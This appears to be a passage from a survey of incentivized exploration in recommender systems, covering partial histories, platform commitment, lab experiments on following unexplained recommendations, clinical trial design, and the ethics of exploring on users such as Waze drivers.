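In the 2020 version of the paper, Immorlica and colleagues list four things that can go wrong when a platform announces a policy. Users may not understand it, may doubt that the platform intends to follow it, may suspect bugs, or may not respond as the model assumes. Partial histories help with each problem. Showing someone a fixed set of reviews is easier to explain and program than running a bandit algorithm. An outside auditor can collect the records that different users received and check that the average ratings differ by no more than chance would explain. Immorlica and colleagues consider such a check virtually impossible for a policy that sends only recommendations.

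The platform still has to follow its plan, and small groups are the hardest to audit. Three reviews of a restaurant can easily all be bad by chance, so an auditor would have to combine many groups to detect that someone had selected the reviews.

Users may also notice that a friend's phone shows a different rating for the same restaurant. Immorlica and colleagues expect these differences to shrink as the records grow, and suggest putting relatives in the same group. New restaurants are another complication, and the simplest way to handle them is to restart the whole procedure whenever one opens.

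The theory also assumes that users learn about the results only from the recommender, apart from limited leakage. Chakarov and colleagues note that their own model differs because its users may already know part of the history.

### Very large constants

The regret rates apply as the number of users grows without limit, and the constants in the proofs are enormous. The three-level policy uses 1,024 × log T batches, and all the blocks fit only if there are more than 10²⁴ users. The interlaced design also sets σ to 1,024 × log T, and under the paper's formula for the maximum number of levels, even three levels require about 10¹⁸⁰ users.

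The guarantee for focus groups is just as loose. For diners who consider every success rate equally likely, N_est is 252, so the proof requires groups of 253 and guarantees only that each group tries both restaurants with a probability of at least 1/3²⁵³, which is less than 10⁻¹²⁰. Yet a group of just two such diners tries both restaurants whenever the first meal is bad, which happens at least a third of the time. The bound is so low because it also covers users who respond to their first 251 results in the least helpful way.

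Immorlica and colleagues simulate focus groups and divide the number of results that an even split would give for the less popular action by the number the groups collect. In the restaurant example, this ratio is 1.43, because an even split would give 1.5 meals at B per group instead of 1.05. For the two-level policy, the bound on regret rises only with the cube root of the ratio, or by 13% in this example. In the simulations, the ratio is acceptable when N_est is small, but it grows quickly as N_est increases. Firm beliefs slow exploration through bare recommendations in the same way.

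### Why a recommendation can still suffice

All of this is consistent with the revelation argument, because a partial history is itself a message. Under that argument's premises, the platform could replace the partial history with a bare recommendation and get just as much exploration.

Partial histories are useful when those premises fail. If the platform doesn't know how optimistic a diner is, it can't always predict which restaurant the diner would choose after reading 20 reviews. It then can't replace the reviews with a recommendation, but the diner can still read them and choose. A user who can't or won't work out why the platform recommends B has no reason to follow the recommendation, but may still respond sensibly to an average rating.

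A platform that shows only genuine records can't blur or summarise them. Koh and Li (2025), in *Balanced Social Learning*, calculate the loss from this restriction in another model, where users are Bayesian and have different tastes. There are two products, and each is either good, worth 1 to everyone, or bad, worth 0. Each user also gets a personal bonus of up to b < 1 from each product. All messages and choices are public. The platform may decide what to release after seeing the results, so users again need to know its policy.

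If the initial probabilities that the two products are good differ by less than b, some users choose each product from the start. The platform can then stay silent for a fixed period, while beliefs stay the same and both products collect reviews, and publish all the reviews afterward. If the silence is long enough, the probability that users eventually make the best choices for their tastes gets as close to 1 as the platform likes, so no other kind of message could do noticeably better.

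If the difference is larger than b, nobody chooses the less promising product at first. Let p be the higher initial probability and q the lower one. Koh and Li prove that the highest probability of success that any messages can achieve is

1 - q × (p - q - b) / (1 - q - b).

With p = 0.6, q = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the limit is 0.94. A platform that releases only genuine results can get arbitrarily close to it if each result changes beliefs only slightly.

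## Whether people believe and follow an unexplained recommendation

A bare recommendation gives the user nothing to check. In the theory, users follow it because they believe that the platform keeps to its announced policy and can work out roughly what the advice is worth under that policy. Slivkins calls these assumptions standard but strong. The second assumption rules out risk aversion and approximate reasoning. It also rules out two reactions specific to this problem, a dislike of being singled out for exploration and a reluctance to follow advice that comes without evidence.

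### A platform that is free to change its policy

The earlier example with R1 = 2 showed why even a platform that cares only about its users may break its promise. How much this damages its credibility depends on how many users are still to come. In the running example, a platform that can send any message it likes will say "choose 2" whenever later users' total expected gain exceeds user 2's expected loss. User 2 can work this out too:

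| Users after user 2 | Platform says "choose 2" if R1 is below | Average R1 behind the message | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | -0.07 | follows |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.17 | refuses |
| 1,000 | 4.69 | 1.85 | refuses |

With only one later user, the platform's interests are close enough to user 2's for its advice to be credible. With two later users, their interests differ too much, so user 2 ignores "choose 2" even when R1 is negative and the advice is sincere. Exploration then can't start until almost no users are left, and full revelation would do better.

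Verifiable evidence could replace the platform's promise. Suppose an auditor can certify that R1 is at most 1 without publishing R1. The platform can obtain the certificate only when the claim is true, and it then has no reason to withhold it because it wants user 2 to explore. From the certificate, user 2 learns that R1 averages 0 and is willing to explore, just as under full commitment.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves a more general result about verifiable evidence. In its model, a sender privately gathers information and then chooses which results to disclose. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run, and so can't tell whether some results are missing. Under general conditions, the sender still does as well as one with full commitment. In both cases, though, the message contains evidence, so it is not a bare recommendation.

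Reputation could also hold the platform to its promised policy. Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, cites theoretical work by Best and Quigley (2022) in which commitment arises from repeated interaction and public summaries. A navigation app faces the same choice on thousands of pairs of roads. If every pair resembled the running example, the promised policy would send the second driver to the back road in a third of cases, and the policy the app is tempted to use would do so in 95%. Drivers could tell which policy the app was using from a published count of these recommendations, but not from a single trip.

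*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested how people behave under different degrees of commitment. Its 384 participants, all students at New York University, played 25 rounds in pairs, with one as the sender and the other as the receiver. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender published a plan for what to say after each colour. The plan was binding with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. When it was not binding, the sender saw the ball and could secretly change the message.

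If the plan always binds, the sender's best plan is to say "red" after every red ball and half of the blue ones. "Red" is then right half the time, which is just enough for the receiver to guess red. A sender who can revise the plan will always say "red". If the plan binds less than half the time, "red" follows more than half of the blue balls, and the receiver should ignore it. If it binds 80% of the time, the sender can compensate for later lies by publishing a more honest plan that says "red" after only 3/8 of the blue balls, because 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1/2. In theory, a platform that departs from its published plan one time in five can therefore persuade users as well as one that never does, as long as users know the odds.

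The students behaved much as predicted. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative a message was by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideal Bayesian receiver. In the 80% group, the published plans scored 0.43 and the revised ones 0.02, so senders who could revise their plans told receivers almost nothing. Receivers relied more on the plan when it was more likely to bind. In other groups, senders could conceal the colour but not misreport it. In the 80% group of this kind, the published plans scored 0.83 and the revised ones 0.99, because a sender who has seen a red ball wants to prove it.

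Some senders didn't use their commitment and chose their plans as if they could still revise them, which Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*. This helps explain why senders who couldn't misreport conveyed more information than those who could, even when every plan was binding. The theory predicts no difference in that case.

### Clinical trials

Li and Slivkins (2022) point out in *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials* that trials routinely keep interim results from patients and doctors, who might otherwise come to favour the treatment that is ahead. Regulation typically requires researchers to fix the design in advance, and informed consent essentially requires them to reveal it to patients. It is therefore plausible to assume that a trial hides the history and commits to a policy. Platforms lack such rules, and Li and Slivkins call the same assumptions substantial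 for recommendation systems.

The difficulty in a trial is getting patients to enrol. Suppose an old treatment is worth either 0.2 or 1.0 to everyone, with equal probability, and a new one is worth 0.5 on average. A patient can get the old treatment outside the trial, where it is worth 0.6 on average. A trial that assigns treatments by coin toss offers an average of 0.55, so the patient stays away.

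Li and Slivkins solve this with two stages. A short warm-up stage collects some data, possibly from paid volunteers. In the main stage, the trial assigns some patients at random and gives the others the treatment that looks better on the warm-up data. If the warm-up has revealed the old treatment's value, a patient who isn't assigned at random expects 0.75. The trial can then assign up to three quarters of patients at random and still offer an expected 0.6. At that maximum, each treatment goes to at least 37.5% of patients, whatever the warm-up showed.

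With two treatments, enrolling is worthwhile exactly when following a recommendation is. Either way, the person gives up action 1 for a policy that sometimes replaces it with action 2, so the average gain from those replacements must be at least zero. With three or more treatments, the recommender's task is harder because its users can switch to any other action, while patients in this model don't know which treatment they are getting and can't change it.

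The trial also has a different aim, which is to estimate how each treatment would have worked for all patients. This requires nearly even random assignment throughout, whereas a recommender should stop exploring once the best action is known. Li and Slivkins's estimates remain valid even if outcomes drift during the trial, with a mean squared error that falls in proportion to 1/T. Their policy stays fixed during the main stage, partly because results often arrive too late to change it.

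### An experiment with 2,600 people

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, tested unexplained recommendations on 2,600 Americans recruited online. Participants chose between two options, A and B. A computer sorted them into groups of four, with two places for each option, and filled the places in random order, giving each person their choice if a place was left.

Option A was worth 300 points to everyone, while B's value differed from person to person. Each participant made two decisions, without feedback in between:

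- In the *aligned* scenario, B was worth 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%.
- In the *conflict* scenario, it was worth 0, 200 or 400 points, with the same probabilities.

Some participants knew only these probabilities, and some knew exactly what B was worth to them. The rest knew the probabilities and received a recommendation, which they knew the computer had chosen to maximise the group's total. In the aligned scenario, "choose B" implies that B is worth about 374 points on average, so following the recommendation is worthwhile. In the conflict scenario, it implies that B is worth only about 274, so a self-interested participant should choose A.

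Overall, about 71.5% of participants followed their recommendation. In the aligned scenario, 80% followed "choose A" and 69% followed "choose B", although the theory predicts 100% for both. In the conflict scenario, 95% followed "choose A", and 38% followed "choose B" against their own interest. The group totals were as follows, with the best possible average calculated from the payoffs:

| Scenario | No information | Recommendation | Full information | Best possible |
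|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1,195 | 1,262 | 1,278 | 1,348 |
| Conflict | 1,010 | 1,031 | 1,077 | 1,148 |

In the aligned scenario, the recommendation was clearly better than no information (p = 0.002) and not significantly different from full information. In the conflict scenario, full information was better than both alternatives, and the recommendation was not significantly better than no information (p = 0.381). This last comparison is imprecise because only 80 groups received no information. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 60.

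The conflict scenario also used a policy that the theory would rule out, because recommending B to half of all participants is not BIC. The computer could have recommended B only to people for whom B was worth 400 points. Following the recommendation would then have been in everyone's interest, and by the revelation argument the predicted total would have equalled that under full information.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was the main reason people followed advice that was bad for them. Almost two thirds of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among participants who received recommendations, 77% of those who got a question wrong made the self-interested choice in the conflict scenario, compared with 85% of those who answered everything correctly. Altruism played little part, and only 0.7% of participants mentioned it when explaining their choices.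 But quiz performance leaves much unexplained, because if everyone had chosen as well as those who answered everything correctly, the share who chose against their own interest would have fallen only from about 20% to 15%.

Many participants seem to have given the recommendation little thought. Half ignored it or never mentioned it when explaining their choices. Participants most often said they had weighed the risks and benefits of the two options, but they showed little sign of having used the recommendation to update their estimates of the risks.

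The experiment used an allocation game rather than a sequential bandit. The computer knew everyone's payoffs from the start, so it had nothing to learn and nobody explored. The conflict of interest came from the limited number of places. Participants chose at the same time and couldn't learn from one another, whereas a driver who has used an app for a year has some idea of how good its advice is. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well a platform can learn, but it tests whether people follow unexplained advice, and about three in ten participants did not.

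How much it matters that some people ignore a recommendation depends on what they do instead. If the platform in the running example knows both rewards, users who follow its advice average 2.60, compared with about 2.25 under full revelation. If those who ignore the advice always take action 1, the recommendation is still better on average unless more than 58% of users ignore it. If they always do the opposite of what the platform recommends, 11% is enough to cancel the advantage. But people also make mistakes with full information. In the experiment, 17% of the fully informed participants didn't choose what was best for them.

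### How good the advice has to be

Ziegler's experiment varied how much people stood to gain from following a recommendation. In its first part, 432 participants in Amsterdam and Munich played 60 rounds in changing pairs. Each decided whether to invest, which paid off only if conditions were good. Good and bad conditions were equally likely, so investing without further information lost money on average. A computer always recommended investing when conditions were good. It sometimes also recommended it when they were bad, and participants knew how often.

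| Expected result of following, if both follow | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| A gain of at least 22 points | 90% |
| A gain of less than 5 points | 78% |
| A loss of more than 5 points | 66% |

These rates include recommendations not to invest. People clearly respond to the quality of advice, but much more gradually than the BIC condition assumes. If a platform leaves its users exactly indifferent, as the threshold policy does, a good number of them will probably refuse its recommendations.

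The reverse error, following a recommendation that should be ignored, is more troubling. In one version of the game, investing was more profitable if the other participant invested too. Theory predicts that nobody in this version would follow a recommendation to invest under the worst policy, but participants invested only 7 percentage points less often than under the best one. When Ziegler later offered similar gambles as plain lotteries with stated odds, only about 12% accepted the one that matched the worst policy.

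Users may also care how a platform divides the gains. Au and Li (2018) added reciprocity to the standard persuasion model and tested it in the laboratory. Dasgupta and colleagues report that receivers were harder to persuade when they already thought the good state more likely, so the sender had to reveal more. Fréchette and colleagues note that senders in this experiment chose the receivers' beliefs directly, so receivers didn't have to do any Bayesian calculation. The results still departed from standard theory, so mistakes in that calculation can't be the only reason people resist persuasion.

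By contrast, Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, report strong support for Kamenica and Gentzkow's model when there is one sender. Receivers followed the suggestions of a deliberately noisy signal.

### Being singled out

Exploration usually requires private messages, because the platform wants one user to try an action while others do something else. Ziegler compared private recommendations with public ones, where both participants knew they had received the same recommendation. He chose the probabilities so that following a recommendation was equally profitable in both cases, but participants followed public recommendations about 5 percentage points more often.

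Public messages had an unexpected advantage partly because private ones were more complex. A participant with a private recommendation had to think about what the other person may have been told, and private messages led to more quiz mistakes and less predictable behaviour. Ziegler attributes about 61% of the advantage to this complexity.

Ziegler attributes the rest to how people reacted to bad advice. Under the private policies, the computer never recommended a bad investment to both participants, so anyone who received such advice was the only one to lose by following it. Participants who had this experience in the first round of a new policy followed recommendations about 13 percentage points less often in later rounds. When both participants received the same bad advice, it had almost no effect on what they did later. People who received good advice while their partner received bad advice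 didn't change their behaviour either, so they don't seem to have objected to unequal treatment as such. He hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

After each round, participants learned what the computer had recommended to the other person. Users of a navigation app aren't told what other drivers were recommended, and may never find out that they were explorers. But a driver who ends up alone on a slow back road may well guess, and the app depends on drivers continuing to use it.

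The second part of the experiment had another 360 participants, some of whom acted as senders and earned money for each person who invested. Senders typically chose the policy that left receivers barely better off for following the recommendation, and when they chose another, it tended to be too aggressive. They underestimated how strongly receivers would react. A company that earns money from exploration could make the same mistake.

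### Hiding information for another reason

People can also do better as a group when they see less. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, tracked what users of Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings, read before making a forecast. Users who viewed more public information put less weight on their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the group's consensus became less accurate. Da and Huang then ran a field experiment with the site, restricting what users could see for randomly selected stocks. The experiment confirmed that independent forecasts produce a better consensus. Estimize hid other users' forecasts from November 2015 on.

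A small calculation shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose ten forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The average of their forecasts then has an error of about 3.2. Suppose instead that the other nine see the first forecast and each move halfway towards it. Their individual errors fall to about 7.1, but the error of the average rises to about 5.7, because the first forecaster's error now affects all ten forecasts.

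The same mechanism causes information cascades, in which private information fails to reach the group. As in incentivised exploration, each person would rather see the information that the group is better off hiding from them. But Estimize had no untried action for anyone to explore, since a company's earnings become known whatever people forecast. It also made no recommendations, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people follow advice.

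### Drivers on unmeasured roads

Hidden exploration also raises the ethical objection that people are used to gather information without being told. The clearest case is Waze, which sends drivers who asked for a good route down roads it has no information about. Kremer and colleagues write that Waze "sacrifices" drivers (their quotation marks) to improve the experience of others.

The platform can't solve this by telling explorers that they are exploring, because the method depends on their not knowing. If user 3 in the running example were told, they would expect to lose 1.73 and would refuse.

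Defenders of unexplained recommendations can reply that the policy is public. Every user knows how often recommendations are exploratory, and under a BIC policy no user expects to do worse than they would with no information. On this view, users accept a small risk of a bad recommendation in return for generally useful advice, much as trial patients agree to random assignment without knowing which treatment they will get.

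The reply works for the policies in the theory, but less well for the companies that motivate the theory, because users who don't know a policy can't be said to have accepted its risks. The information about Waze comes from its president's admission, not from a policy that drivers could read before setting out. Kremer and colleagues also describe the formula behind TripAdvisor's rankings as a company secret.

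The guarantee of no expected loss also depends on users refusing bad policies, because otherwise nothing forces the platform to keep to BIC ones. The experiments suggest that many people would not refuse, since some participants followed advice that was bad for them on average even after being told exactly how the computer chose it. A platform could explore well beyond the BIC limit before its users noticed, and those who understood the policy least would probably bear most of the losses. Someone other than the users would have to enforce the limit, as regulators do for clinical trials.

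Even when a policy respects the limit, the benchmark is only how well users would do if they knew nothing. Early users would do better with the platform's records, and the BIC condition doesn't settle whether they have a moral right to see them. The objection to withholding them is weaker for a commuter, who may explore on a few journeys and benefit from other drivers' exploration on hundreds, than for a patient who chooses a treatment once.

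Letting users opt out would bring the practice closer to informed consent, but those who opted out would have to receive no advice. If they received the best advice the records allow, every early user would have reason to opt out and exploration would stop. Similarly, a patient who declines to join a trial doesn't get to see its interim results.

A platform could also limit the loss it knowingly imposes on anyone. The threshold policy in the running example eventually explores even when R1 is close to 5, and the explorer's expected loss is then almost 5. If the platform never explored when R1 was above 2, no explorer would lose more than 2 on average, and only users 2 and 3 would ever have to explore. Later users would still receive 88% of the potential gain over silence, because exploration helps most when action 1 has turned out badly.
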